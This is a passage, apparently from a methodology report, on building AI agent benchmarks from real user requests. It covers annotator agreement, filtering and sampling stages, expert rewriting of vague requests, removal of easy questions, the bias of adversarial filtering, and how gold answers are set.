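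The human labels need checking too. In *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026), two trained assistants separately labelled the intent of 1,600 chatbot sessions and reached a kappa of 0.842. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two people judged whether 300 chatbot conversations had been completed, partly completed or not completed, and their kappa was only 0.25. They disagreed mostly about conversations with no concrete task, such as one where the user just typed "Hi". When people disagree this much, a classifier can't match them both, and builders should clarify what the labels mean before trying to improve the classifier.

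### An early automatic filter

The filter behind Arena-Hard (2024) selected prompts for quality, not for whether their answers could be checked. Li and colleagues grouped 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. The team discarded prompts that scored below six and topics that averaged below five, then took two prompts from each of 250 randomly chosen topics. Scoring all 200,000 prompts would have cost about $500.

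Specificity is the quality closest to having a checkable answer, but a prompt could lack it and still get six points. The creativity criterion may even favour prompts with no single right answer. This filter suited Arena-Hard, which kept open-ended prompts, but it wouldn't be enough for a benchmark with gold answers. Li and colleagues checked GPT-4 Turbo's labels on 200 prompts against the majority vote of three other language models and found 85.6% agreement. Agreement with people would be stronger evidence, since the models may make the same mistakes about what makes a good prompt.

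### Rejection and sampling in RealClawBench

Lv and colleagues published the number of records left after each stage of building RealClawBench:

| Stage | Left | What the builders did | Type of step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 450,766 | Collected the logs | Starting point |
| Sessions | 110,170 | Grouped calls by session; dropped sessions with only automatic text | Mostly regrouping |
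| Sessions with tools | 76,155 | Kept sessions in which the agent had tools | Choosing the population |
| Cleaned sessions | 40,713 | Removed scheduled jobs and other messages from software | Rejection |
| High-quality pool | 6,995 | Removed duplicates, greetings, secrets and requests with unclear intent or unsuitable length | Rejection |
| Scorable sessions | 5,260 | Removed failed or unclear sessions with no verifiable final state | Rejection |
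| Candidate tasks | 414 | Selected sessions and built tasks from them | Mostly sampling |
| Final tasks | 281 | Removed ambiguous, unstable or unreproducible tasks | Rejection |

The final number of records is 0.06% of the starting number, but this isn't the share of requests that can be checked, because one request can involve many calls and many of the records came from software rather than people. The largest percentage drop, from 5,260 to 414, is mostly due to sampling, although some sessions may have been dropped because the builders couldn't turn them into working tasks.

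A random sample keeps roughly the same mix of requests, but rejection changes the mix if some kinds of request fail more often than others. The step that cut the sessions by 25%, from 6,995 to 5,260, may therefore have affected the benchmark more than the next step, which cut them by 92%. Discarding failed sessions may also have removed hard requests that a better agent could have completed.

The table doesn't give the share of requests with checkable answers either. The 5,260 scorable sessions are 75% of the high-quality pool, but earlier filters had already removed requests with unclear intent. After this count, while writing the verifiers, the builders also removed tasks that needed subjective or aesthetic judgement. The proportion also varies between periods, since 512 of 606 high-quality sessions (84%) were scorable in a later set of logs.

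Lv and colleagues compared the 281 final tasks with the 76,155 logged sessions on four measures to check whether these steps had changed the mix. The Jensen-Shannon divergence was 0.029 bits for task type, 0.023 for the number of user turns, 0.045 for the number of tools available and 0.023 for the number of tool calls. These low values indicate that the benchmark closely resembles the logs on all four measures.

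None of the four measures subjectivity, however. Suppose half the requests in a log are for documents and half are for code, and 40% of each are subjective. Removing every subjective request leaves the split between documents and code unchanged, so the divergence by task type is zero. The divergence by subjectivity is about 0.24 bits, because the log is 40% subjective and the benchmark is entirely objective. That is more than five times the largest value that Lv and colleagues found. Their check therefore can't show whether RealClawBench lost many subjective requests. To find out, someone would have to label a random sample of the original, unfiltered sessions for subjectivity.

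### What the score leaves open

If builders know what share of requests is checkable, they can work out how much a benchmark score reveals about an agent's success overall. Let $c$ be that share, $s$ the agent's success rate on checkable requests and $S$ its success rate on all requests. The agent could fail every other request or succeed at every one, so

$$cs \leq S \leq cs + (1-c).$$

If 60% of requests are checkable and an agent solves 70% of those, it succeeds on 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of all requests. The other 40% of requests could add 0 to 40 percentage points, so its overall success rate is between 42% and 82%. Adding more checkable tasks would make the 70% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't narrow this range.

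The range can also be too wide to tell which of two agents is better. A second agent that solves 60% of the checkable requests would have an overall success rate between 36% and 76%. It could be better overall despite its lower benchmark score if it gave much better advice.

An agent may perform differently on the requests that a benchmark leaves out. When Ceron and colleagues tested three language models, analytical queries produced more unsafe and unfair responses than factual ones. Safety and fairness aren't the same as success at a task, but the result is a reason not to apply the 70% to the excluded requests.

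Scoring some of the remaining requests with rubrics would narrow the range. If rubrics covered half of them, and the agent succeeded on half of those, its overall success rate would be between 52% and 72%.

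## Rewriting vague requests with domain experts

A request can pass screening and still be too vague to score. The user may have left out the year, or used a word that specialists define in several ways. Builders then have to decide how much of the request to keep. Some keep the user's wording and discard requests that need repair, while others turn each open question into a closed one. Builders can also use requests only as evidence of what people want, and have experts write new questions to match.

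### Keeping the user's words

AgenticFinBench keeps the users' wording almost unchanged, so no expert has to guess what the user meant. An expert who fills in a missing detail may fill in the wrong one, and the mistake is hard to spot because the new question looks complete. Keeping the original wording also tests the agent on the same loose phrasing it would meet in a product.

But requests that make no sense on their own are lost, and scoring is harder. If a user asks how a company is doing, one response may discuss profits and another the share price, and whoever writes the rubric has to decide whether to accept both.

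### Turning an open question into a closed one

Li and colleagues went further in LiveAgentBench. They wanted every question to have one fixed answer, but to test the same abilities as the post it came from. They worked in this order:

1. They collected public posts, with a language model picking out those that had attachments so that questions about images, audio and video wouldn't get lost.
2. They dropped posts that a simple search could answer or that needed no tools. This left 1,112 user cases.
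3. A language model drafted the steps a person might take to solve each case, then listed the abilities and environments those steps required. If a step involved getting data from a government website and drawing a conclusion from it, the ability was reasoning and the environments were the website and a browser.
4. The team chose annotators to suit each category of task. The annotators wrote questions around the listed abilities and environments, and changed open wording until the answer was short, stable and unambiguous. They also wrote down the steps that led to it.
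5. The team repeated the extraction on the new question and compared the result with the original. If more than half of the abilities and environments no longer matched, they took the task out and rebuilt it.
6. Other annotators followed the written steps to see whether they really produced the answer, and two more people answered each question independently.

The result was 374 tasks in 104 everyday scenarios. This total includes tasks that annotators invented, so it doesn't mean that a third of the 1,112 cases were kept. Li and colleagues don't report how many tasks the annotators invented, so the share based on real posts is unknown.

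The comparison in step 5 will catch a rewrite that no longer needs, say, a video player, but not one that changes what the person wanted to know. Someone who asks which laptop to buy and someone who asks which of five named laptops is lightest both need an agent that can search, read product pages and compare them. The two questions could match perfectly on abilities and environments, even though the second person already has a shortlist and cares about weight.

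Wong and colleagues converted user queries in a similar way for WideSearch. They started with a large pool of queries, many of them ambiguous. Annotators picked out those that could become large collection tasks, then rewrote each as a clear question with set table columns. Much of the narrowing therefore happened before any rewriting, because queries that didn't suit a table were unlikely to be selected.

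### The university request, edit by edit

One of the invented requests in the section on screening shows what these edits involve:

> Which universities should I apply to for a civil engineering master's, and are my grades enough?

WideSearch has a published item on nearly the same subject. In it, the applicant wants to start a full-time civil engineering master's in 2026 and asks for the minimum grade point average (GPA) for admission to the Ivy League universities in the US and the Group of Eight in Australia. The edits below are a guess at how a rewriter might turn the vague request into this item.

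The rewriter fixes the population by replacing "which universities" with a closed list of two eight-member groups, so the answer has 16 rows. This edit takes the most away from the applicant, who wanted help choosing the universities. The two groups are also famous for reasons other than civil engineering, and neither MIT nor Stanford is in the Ivy League. The list is stable because membership rarely changes, but if one of the 16 doesn't offer the degree, the rewriter has to decide whether it still gets a row.

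**Period.** Specifying a 2026 start barely changes the applicant's request, since they presumably had a year in mind. It makes the question more precise, but universities tend to update their admissions pages for each intake, so an agent tested in 2027 may find only the later requirements. The gold answer would still be correct for 2026, but the agent might need an archived page to confirm it.

Rewriting "Are my grades enough" as a question about the minimum GPA defines "enough" as meeting that minimum, but a selective course may reject most of the people who do. The applicant would learn more from the typical grades of those admitted, though universities may not publish them. "Minimum" can also be ambiguous, because a university may set one threshold for all its graduate students and a higher one for engineers, or call its figure a recommendation.

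Some universities publish no minimum GPA. Wong and colleagues illustrate an agent's mistake with a simplified version of the item, which tells the agent to write "no minimum GPA specified" in such cases. This is fairer than demanding a number that doesn't exist, but an agent that searched badly and found nothing can write the same words and get the cell right.

**Unit.** American universities generally use a four-point GPA scale, while Australian ones may use a seven-point scale or a percentage. The rewriter can ask for each figure as published or have the agent convert them all to one scale. Published figures are easier to check because universities disagree about conversion. But an applicant with grades from a third country then has to convert them alone, which was part of the original question.

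**Output format.** The answer becomes a table with columns for country, university, alliance and minimum GPA. This does the applicant little harm, and they might have wanted a table anyway. The format mainly helps the scoring program, which can match rows by university and compare cells.

The edited question does test something useful. Wong and colleagues describe an agent that looked for Harvard's GPA requirement, found 3.0 out of 4.0 on a University of Houston page, and entered it in Harvard's row. An error like that could easily mislead a real applicant. But the question can't show whether an agent would recommend suitable universities, and its answer can change. A builder who wanted to keep it for several years would have to save the admissions pages or replace the gold answer for each intake.

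In another item with a similar problem, a parent asks for the top five universities in each of five broad subjects, along with their application deadlines and fees, which can change every year. In one copy of Wong and colleagues' dataset, the parent says only that their son is about to start university applications. The copy used by EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, specifies postgraduate applications in 2025. This settles the level of study and the year, but postgraduate deadlines often differ between courses at the same university. The EvalScope copy also includes the instruction "Don't ask me any questions", which few parents would give to someone advising their child.

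### Using requests as a map of demand

If closing a question removes so much of it, a builder may prefer to have experts write new ones. The builder counts which subjects and kinds of task appear in real requests, then asks the experts to write questions in the same proportions. DeepResearch Bench follows this approach. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), from the AI company StepFun, describes the benchmark as 100 PhD-level research tasks in 22 domains.

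*FinFIRST* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method more fully for financial research. The team used 18 fields to describe the financial requests people make, such as the market, the time period, the type of calculation and whether the user named a source. Combining all 18 would have produced many implausible questions, so they planned the benchmark's coverage along six dimensions. More than 50 finance professionals wrote questions to fit this plan, and the team kept redirecting them towards gaps in coverage. The experts also compiled a list of 138 financial sources, with notes on how authoritative each was and what it was good for.

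This method keeps people's private messages out of the published questions and lets builders include important work that is rare in the logs. The experts can also make each question precise from the start. Wang and colleagues required each question to be clear about the company or other subject, the dates, the definition, the unit and the precision wherever they affected the answer. The university request lacked much the same details.

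However, matching the mix of requests doesn't guarantee that anyone would ask the individual questions. One *FinFIRST* question asks for Meta's 2025 advertising revenue in the US and Canada as a percentage of all US social media advertising revenue. The gold answer, which anyone with the two reports can check, is $85.278 billion divided by $117.70 billion, or 72.45%. But only the first figure includes Canada, so the result isn't quite Meta's share of any market. A client who wanted that share would probably want an analyst to point out the mismatch, but the scoring gives points for finding the figures, dividing them and rounding correctly.

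The map's categories also leave out some features of real requests. Users may write in fragments, misremember company names or want reassurance about a bad investment, and the experts' questions will normally lack these features unless someone deliberately adds them. StepFun argues more broadly that most academic benchmarks for research agents, including DeepResearch Bench, don't capture the variety of real research needs. StepFun was presenting its own benchmark as a remedy, so it had an interest in finding the others inadequate.

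### How much the added details matter

The best evidence on whether unnatural details like those in LiveAgentBench affect scores comes from coding. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon et al., 2026) compared what people type to coding agents with 1,229 task descriptions from two versions of SWE-bench. It used the 718 opening messages that asked for a bug fix or a new feature in a public collection of more than 6,000 sessions.

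A language model labelled the kinds of information in each text. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated only the problem or the feature they wanted, sometimes with extras such as a link or a date. Only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that sparse. The rest also included details such as how the software should behave or how to reproduce the fault. Casual language was used in 87% of the real requests, while 94% of the benchmark descriptions used formal language.

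The gap shows how much detail a builder would have to add to make a typical request resemble a typical benchmark task. It doesn't directly measure the effect of rewriting, because SWE-bench descriptions come from reports that people wrote for a project's maintainers. The requests also differ from benchmark tasks more in content than in length. The real requests averaged 1,427 characters, compared with 1,672 to 2,776 in the coding benchmarks that Kim and colleagues examined. Some users may be pasting in long error messages without explaining what they want.

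Kim and colleagues measured the effect on scores by having a language model rewrite the descriptions of 381 selected SWE-bench tasks to be sparse and casual. The software and the correct fix stayed the same. All seven models they tested solved fewer tasks with the new descriptions, with an average drop of 6.4 percentage points. Scores fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 points on new features. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, although the models in second to fifth place had started within two points of one another.

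Kim and colleagues also removed the information one piece at a time to see which parts mattered. These are the average results for bug fixes across four models:

| What the agent was told | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Full description, original wording | 56% |
| Full description, casual wording | 56% |
| Same, without extras such as links and dates | 54% |
| Same, also without details of the user's system | 55% |
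| Same, also without steps to reproduce the fault | 54% |
| The problem alone | 46% |

Almost all the loss came in the final step, when the agent no longer knew how the software was supposed to behave. For new features, adding the user's reason for wanting the feature helped most, by 3.4 points on average. Changing the style had no significant effect on either kind of task.

This suggests that experts rewriting requests mostly don't need to tidy the prose, since slang and missing capital letters have little effect on scores, at least in coding tasks. Stating the desired result has a much larger effect. It may well be necessary for fair scoring, but it also gives the agent help that most users don't provide, so the score will probably be higher than in practice.

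However, part of the 8-point drop may be unfair to the agents, because the tests that decide whether a bug is fixed still require the behaviour set out in the original description. Suppose a user reports that a program crashes on an empty file. One agent makes it return an empty result and another makes it show a clear error message. The user might be happy with either, but the tests may pass only one. A builder who removes detail from a question therefore needs to check that the scoring rule doesn't still depend on it.

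The models in the experiment weren't the strongest available, and stronger ones may be better at inferring what a user wants from the surrounding code. The agents also couldn't ask the user clarifying questions.

### Keeping the vagueness and letting the agent ask

A person who received the university request would probably start by asking about the applicant's grades and where they wanted to study. Most benchmarks don't let agents do this. Wong and colleagues list asking for clarification as one of the ways agents fail in WideSearch. That is reasonable once annotators have made a question precise, but the benchmark then penalises what would have been a good response to the original query.

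Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Agents Should Ask*, built a benchmark called DiscoBench to test whether agents ask when they should. They began with clear questions that take several searches to answer, then made some of the steps vague. Suppose a question depends on the birthplace of a particular novelist. The vague version might describe the novelist only by a prize that two people have won, so the agent can't tell which one the user means. The 211 questions contain 463 such problems, of four kinds:

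- In 38%, several people or things fit the description.
- In 27%, the question contains a factual mistake.
- In 24%, the question doesn't specify which version or date it refers to.
- In 11%, it doesn't specify a standard, such as the basis for a ranking.

At each step the agent can search, ask the user a question, or answer. If it asks about the right thing, another language model plays the user and gives the agent a clue prepared in advance. This lets the benchmark keep a single gold answer without putting all the details in the question.

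The best of the 11 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, answered 43.1% of the questions correctly when the instructions didn't mention ambiguity. Reminding the models to look for ambiguity and ask about it when necessary raised the average from 28.6% to 33.7% among the ten with usable results in both conditions. Some models hardly asked at all. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 clarifying questions per task, although these were usually good.

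Tao and colleagues also tested five of the models on the clear versions, and every score rose by more than 26 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Doubao on the clear questions (81.0% to 71.4%) but lower on the vague ones (40.8% to 43.1%). Clarifying every question before testing, rather than leaving some of the vagueness in, may therefore change which model comes out ahead.

When models searched and then asked the user, they got past the vague step 93.4% of the time. They succeeded 56.5% of the time when they guessed without much searching, and 51.9% when they searched repeatedly and then guessed. The benefit of asking is partly due to the benchmark's design, because Tao and colleagues chose places where one clue from the user would resolve the problem. The low figure for repeated searching may also reflect harder steps, since an agent has more reason to keep searching when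 the answer is hard to find.

In DiscoBench, both the vagueness and the user are artificial. A real person may not know the answer to the agent's question, may answer a different one, or may give up after the second question. The benchmark also leaves out questions of preference, which would matter for the university request. The agent could ask about the applicant's grades, budget and preferred countries, and the part about entry requirements would then have a factual answer, but there would still be no gold answer to where they should apply.

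Builders who have logs of whole conversations could make this kind of test more realistic. Users often supply the missing details in their second or third message, and those messages could serve as the clues. If no such message exists, an expert has to invent the details, as in an ordinary rewrite, but the question can stay as vague as the user left it because the agent gets the details only if it asks.

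### What the experts add

A rewriter who doesn't know a field can correct a request's grammar but may not notice what is missing from it. For example, companies sometimes restate an earlier year's profits, and a group's accounts differ from its parent company's. A rewriter unaware of this could write a question about "last year's profit" that seems clear but has several defensible answers. Experts are also better placed to recognise acceptable alternatives. Wang and colleagues had their finance experts record other valid sources, equivalent definitions and allowable rounding differences with each answer.

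Experts also judge whether a question is worth asking. Reviewers for *FinFIRST* rejected or revised questions that depended on trivial facts or artificial traps. Their judgement can be wrong, as the question about Meta shows. Experts may also use terms that users wouldn't know, or focus on distinctions that matter only to other experts. To catch these problems, someone could compare each rewritten question with the original request and check whether the user would still recognise it as theirs.

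Not every rewrite needs an expert. Tao and colleagues relied on six undergraduates from different disciplines, one expert instructor and two inspectors to make the questions in DiscoBench vague. Most of that work involved facts from encyclopaedias and search results, which a careful student can check. Li and colleagues used dozens of annotators for LiveAgentBench and had experts review and add to the data.

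A language model is cheaper still, and *MiroEval* used one to rewrite its users' queries. The results in *RealSWE* suggest that models can do some of this work well. After one model had sorted and rephrased 403 coding tasks, a second model checked them all against the same criteria as human reviewers, and Kim and colleagues had to discard only 22. But the rewriting model started with a full description and only had to rephrase it. Filling in a detail that the user never mentioned is harder, because the model may choose something plausible that the user didn't mean. None of these projects tested experts, general annotators and language models on the same vague requests, so the size of the experts' advantage is unknown.

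### Settling disagreements

For *FinFIRST*, Wang and colleagues had a second expert solve each question from scratch. If the two answers differed, the team looked for the cause. The experts might have used different versions of a filing, for instance, or read the question differently. The team then decided based on the strongest evidence, rather than bringing in a third expert and taking a vote.

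Tracing the cause of a disagreement takes longer than voting, but two experts can easily share a mistake if both rely on the same outdated report. It also separates mistakes from ambiguous questions, as the reviews for *DeepSearchQA* did. A majority vote would hide an ambiguity by marking one reading as correct.

Wang and colleagues also ran several language models on the draft questions to look for remaining ambiguities and outdated evidence. The experts made all the decisions, but a model's unexpected answer could reveal a reading that neither expert had considered.

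### Time and money

There are few figures on how much time or money rewriting takes. Neither Li and colleagues nor Wong and colleagues report how long their annotators spent on it or what they were paid. Wong and colleagues do report that people took an average of 2.33 hours to answer a WideSearch question, based on 100 of the 200 tasks. At that rate, answering all 200 once would take about 470 hours. If an ambiguity is found only after someone has compiled the answer, part of that work may need repeating.

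In *FinFIRST*, Wang and colleagues kept 123 questions, or 9.78% of the candidates, so the experts must have produced about 1,260. If we assume that each draft took an hour, each accepted question represents about ten hours of writing before review, though some of the rejected drafts were probably duplicates or more than were needed. GPQA's reported cost works out at more than $240 a question, but its experts wrote multiple-choice questions from scratch.

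Rewriting might cost less than that because the user has already supplied the subject, or more if the expert has to read a long conversation to work out what the user meant. A builder could find out by timing experts on a few dozen requests before committing to the full set. The trial would also show how many requests the experts can repair without guessing.

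## Removing or hardening questions that are too easy

Once experts have clarified a request, it may turn out to be too easy for an agent test. "What's the minimum wage for a 17-year-old?" has a checkable answer once someone adds a country and a date, but an agent can find it with one search. Many real requests are like this because a web page usually already has what people need to know. Almost every agent gets these questions right, so they cost money to run and do little to distinguish agents.

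Deleting easy questions changes what the score means. Suppose 70% of a product's requests are easy, and one agent succeeds on 95% of those and 40% of the rest. Its users see a success rate of 78.5%, but it scores 40% on a benchmark made only of the harder requests. A second agent scores 45% on that benchmark but succeeds on only 85% of the easy requests, perhaps because it turns simple questions into long research projects. It has the higher benchmark score, but its users see a success rate of only 73%. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that keeping only the questions a model fails can stop a benchmark from testing skills that the task needs but that model already has. A later model could lose one of those skills without its score falling.

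### Memory tests and effort tests

Builders mostly filter questions by whether a model can answer them from parametric knowledge and by how much effort they take. The table gives the rules for three benchmarks. It includes *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) because the paper explains its filters clearly, although annotators wrote its questions from 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins instead of starting from user requests.

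| Benchmark | Removes a question if | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| WideSearch | a model without tools answers it fully | attempts by several strong models |
| WideSearch | a person needs under 10 minutes, or fewer than 10 web pages | records kept while compiling the gold answer |
| LiveAgentBench | simple retrieval answers it, or it needs no tool | a screen of the original posts, partly by a language model |
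| LiveAgentBench | the finished task takes fewer than two steps | the annotator's written solution |
| OfficeQA Pro | a frontier model knows the answer | attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 |
| OfficeQA Pro | two strong agents both solve it (moved to an easy set) | attempts by agents using the same two models |

Wong and colleagues' first rule rejects a question only if a model answers it fully, meaning completely and correctly, so the question about Taylor Swift concerts would stay even if a model could recall 532 of the 533. *GISA* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 373 search questions, uses the same all-or-nothing test with a single model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with its reasoning mode switched off. The model might have recalled more with reasoning on.

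WideSearch's effort test requires a question to take a minimum amount of time and a minimum number of web pages to answer. A question that takes three hours inside one long annual report would fail on the page count, so the test selects for breadth as well as effort. Li and colleagues had a language model predict which tools each LiveAgentBench request would need. This takes little effort, but the prediction can be wrong, since a model may have learned a fact in training that a person would have to look up.

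Models can answer more questions from memory than builders expect. Some could give the average forward interest rates implied by US Treasury yields in December 1995 without looking anything up. Filtering out questions that models could answer from memory left 246 for *OfficeQA Pro*. The 113 that both agents solved went into the easy set, and the other 133 became the benchmark. By the time the paper came out, newer models could answer some of the 133 from memory too.

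Working from memory, without documents or tools, three newer models got under 3% of the answers exactly right. But they came within 5% of the correct figure on 17% to 24% of the questions, so models could answer many more questions from memory under a looser scoring rule. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2* describes a stricter filter for the second version that also removed questions models could answer through web search, without the document collection. GPT-5.4 had answered 11.3% of the original questions that way.

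### Making an easy question harder

A builder who wants to keep the minimum-wage question could make it harder by adding a constraint, such as asking about a 17-year-old in the second year of an apprenticeship. The question could also require combining two sources, by asking how many hours at that rate would pay for a monthly bus pass in a named city. Or it could ask for a full list of the EU countries that set a lower minimum wage for under-18s, with the rates. A 17-year-old might ask either of the first two questions, but the third sounds more like one from a policy researcher, so it changes the user as well as the difficulty.

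Full lists are hard because small error rates add up. An agent that gets each row right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, has only a 59% chance of producing a perfect 533-row table. The number of South Korean presidents often appears directly in search results, so Zhu and colleagues asked instead for a table of all the presidents showing whether each one declared martial law. Their annotators also had to do a quick search to check that no web page already had the finished answer.

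*LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) joins sources in chains where each step needs something from the previous answer. One chain finds the elementary schools in the neighbourhoods around Clinton Hill in Brooklyn, keeps those with average class sizes of ten or fewer over several years, and picks the one with the fewest violent incidents. That takes eight steps, and an agent that gets each one right 95% of the time would finish correctly only about 66% of the time. The dependence between steps matters because an agent that can skip to the last one avoids most of the work.

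Jason Wei and colleagues released BrowseComp in 2025. According to Wang and colleagues, annotators wrote each of its 1,266 questions by choosing a fact and adding conditions until only that fact satisfied them all. They then checked that up to five simple searches didn't reveal the answer and that leading models of the time couldn't answer the question. If another person could find the answer within ten minutes, the annotators made the question harder.

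*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) quotes one of these questions, which asks for the name of a short-lived 1990s TV series from clues about three of its stars: one was born in Tennessee, one immigrated from the Caribbean, and one had a father who spent over 30 years in law enforcement. Anyone given the answer can check these clues fairly quickly, but the search for it has no obvious starting point. People do search for TV series they half remember, but they are more likely to remember the plot than where an actor was born.

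Zhu and colleagues object that questions built backwards from answers often differ greatly from what people want to know, and that some may be impossible to solve by searching forwards. It's also hard to establish that the answer is unique, because the annotator knows that one answer fits but would have to rule out every other candidate. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which reworked BrowseComp to use a fixed collection of documents, dropped 13 questions because they had ambiguous or multiple answers. In another faulty question, the clues mixed up two people with the same name, one who wrote a book and one who returned to acting.

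### Hard for the wrong reasons

The Clinton Hill question is hard because it takes a lot of work, but two careful people should end up with the same school. If a question is ambiguous, careful people can reach different answers however long they spend. An obscure question may require finding one particular page, which depends partly on luck and on the search engine. Agents get low scores on all three kinds of question, but only questions like the Clinton Hill one clearly measure how well they carry out a long task.

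Human attempts help to distinguish questions that take a lot of work from those whose answers are obscure. Several people with enough time, checking one another's work, can solve nearly all of WideSearch, which suggests that its difficulty comes mostly from the amount of work. By contrast, people who tried BrowseComp questions for *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) solved 30% using only web search, though they had to spend at least two hours before giving up. Obscure questions may still be worth including in a benchmark for investigators, whose job can depend on finding one document, but they are a poor substitute for ordinary requests.

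Filtering for difficulty also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong gold answer, and a model fails all of these but only 20% of the other 950. Keeping only the questions it fails leaves 240, including all 50 faulty ones, so their share rises from 5% to 21%.

This may be part of the problem with *Humanity's Last Exam*, whose builders tried to filter out questions that existing models could answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely examined 99 of its physics questions and found 16 with a wrong or unphysical reference answer. The answer to another question, about how long a material lasts under repeated stress, depended on the maximum number of cycles. The reference answer assumed 10 million, but 1 million is an equally standard choice.

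The remedy is to have people review the failures. *ARCH-B* (2026) tested four models on 2,200 generated questions and manually reviewed the 1,013 that at most two models answered correctly. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean web-browsing benchmark, describes checking every concrete model answer that differed from the gold answer, in case it was also valid. When agents gave conflicting answers on *OfficeQA Pro*, reviewers checked them, reworded ambiguous questions and corrected wrong gold answers.

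Comparing two models can also expose faults in questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping a question if a strong model's solve rate was at least 12.5 percentage points above a weak model's, or if the weak model never solved it. According to the report, questions on which the weak model does better often have a problem, such as an incorrect but plausible answer. The rule was meant to find questions with a useful reward signal for training. In a benchmark, it would be partly circular, because choosing questions on which the stronger model does better helps to confirm that it's stronger. It would be safer to use the rule only to decide which questions people should check.

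### Searching or confirming

BrowseComp is meant to test search, but *LiveBrowseComp* presents evidence that agents often use search to confirm what they already suspect. Without any tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. This figure is higher than a single-attempt score would be, but it is still high for questions that leading models had failed when annotators wrote them.

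In a second experiment, six models could search a collection of documents from which the researchers had removed everything that supported the correct answer. Their average success rate was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% when they had no tools. This shows that searching can lead agents away from a correct answer, but it doesn't clearly prove that they use search only for confirmation, because the collection still contained misleading documents and dropping a hunch after failing to find support for it can be sensible.

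The search records are more direct evidence. For every model examined, more than half the queries used key information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved document. When a search returned evidence for the correct answer, the models used it within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

The researchers then built 335 new questions, each depending on a fact published in the previous 90 days, and left out widely reported events. Three people tried each question, and the researchers removed it if any of them solved it within 30 minutes. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With search, the 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. A separate group of people solved 31% of the new questions and 30% of those in BrowseComp, so the new questions don't seem to be harder for someone who has to search.

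Some models changed rank. GLM 5.1 fell from 68.0% to 33.9%, while DeepSeek v3.2 fell only from 51.4% to 37.6% and overtook it. But the two rankings still had a correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the same order), so BrowseComp remains a fair guide to which agents search well.

It isn't obvious that a benchmark based on user requests should exclude questions a model can answer from memory. Someone who wants a fact probably doesn't mind whether the agent already knew it, as long as the answer is right and comes with a source. Excluding these questions makes sense if the benchmark is meant to measure searching, but if it's meant to measure how useful an agent is, this removes some of the requests the agent handles best.

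### Keeping only what a model fails

The simplest way to filter out easy questions is to run a model on each one once and keep those it gets wrong. But a model's answers vary between runs, so some of the remaining questions will be easy ones that the model usually gets right.

Suppose there are 1,000 questions. The model solves 300 of them 10% of the time and the other 700 of them 90% of the time:

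| | 300 hard questions | 700 easy questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in the first run | 30 | 630 | 660 |
| Failed in the first run, so kept | 270 | 70 | 340 |
| Kept questions solved in a second run | 27 | 63 | 90 |

By design, the model scored 0% on the remaining 340 questions in the first run. In a second run, the same model scores 90/340, or about 26%, without having improved. *Humanity's Last Exam* attributes its models' above-zero scores to this kind of randomness between runs, and warns that small changes near zero aren't strong evidence of progress.

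Rerunning the model doesn't make comparisons with other models fair. Suppose a second model also solves 66% of the original 1,000 questions. If it finds the same questions hard, it will also score about 26% on the benchmark. But if its failures are unrelated to the first model's, it will still score 66% after the filtering. The model used for filtering would then score 40 points lower, even though the two are equally good on the original questions. Real models presumably fall between these two cases, with close relatives of the filtering model losing the most points.

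*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found signs of this in older language models. A tested model's rank never improved when it shared a pretrained base with the filter. The paper suggests that the overall ranking may also change because a strong filter leaves questions so hard that models are mostly guessing.

*DRBENCHER* (2026), which generates research questions automatically, reports that 78.8% of the questions that passed one model's filter also passed a weaker Llama model's filter. The paper concludes that the choice of model only affects how hard the questions are. This seems too strong, because a weaker model should find the questions at least as hard. The loss of about a fifth of them suggests that luck or other differences between the models also affected the selection.

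### Making the filter fairer

Running the model several times removes most of the luck. In the example, keeping only questions that the model solves at most once in five runs would leave about 276 questions, nearly all from the hard group. The model would score about 10% on them in a new run, its true rate on hard questions. *AutoCodeBench* (2025) uses a more cautious filter, dropping a programming problem only if a fairly capable model solves it in all ten attempts. In the example, that filter would remove only about a third of the easy questions and almost none of the hard ones.

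Running one model more times doesn't correct for its particular weaknesses, so builders should also use models from different companies. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to choose the hardest groups of tasks from a pool of 599. Choosing groups by average score also makes the result less sensitive to one lucky answer. But a model from a fourth company may still have an advantage, because nobody selected the tasks for its failures. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety, checks for this bias by comparing the model families that filtered its questions with models that weren't used for filtering. Agent benchmarks could make the same comparison.

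Builders can also keep the easy questions and report the score on them separately, as *OfficeQA Pro* does with its 113. If they know what share of real requests is easy, they can weight the two scores accordingly to approximate the success rate users experience. The easy set doesn't have to be large. For an agent that succeeds on about 95% of easy requests, a random sample of 100 is enough to estimate that rate to within about four percentage points.

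## Establishing the correct answer and the scoring rule

A question that passes the difficulty filters needs a gold answer, if it doesn't already have one, and a rule for comparing responses with it. A mistake in either can make a good agent look bad, and you can't tell this from the final score.

### Making a gold answer

The usual method is to have two people answer the question separately and bring in a third if they disagree. For LiveAgentBench, Li and colleagues didn't show the first two people a reference answer. If their answers differed, a third person checked whether the task was ambiguous and gave the final answer.

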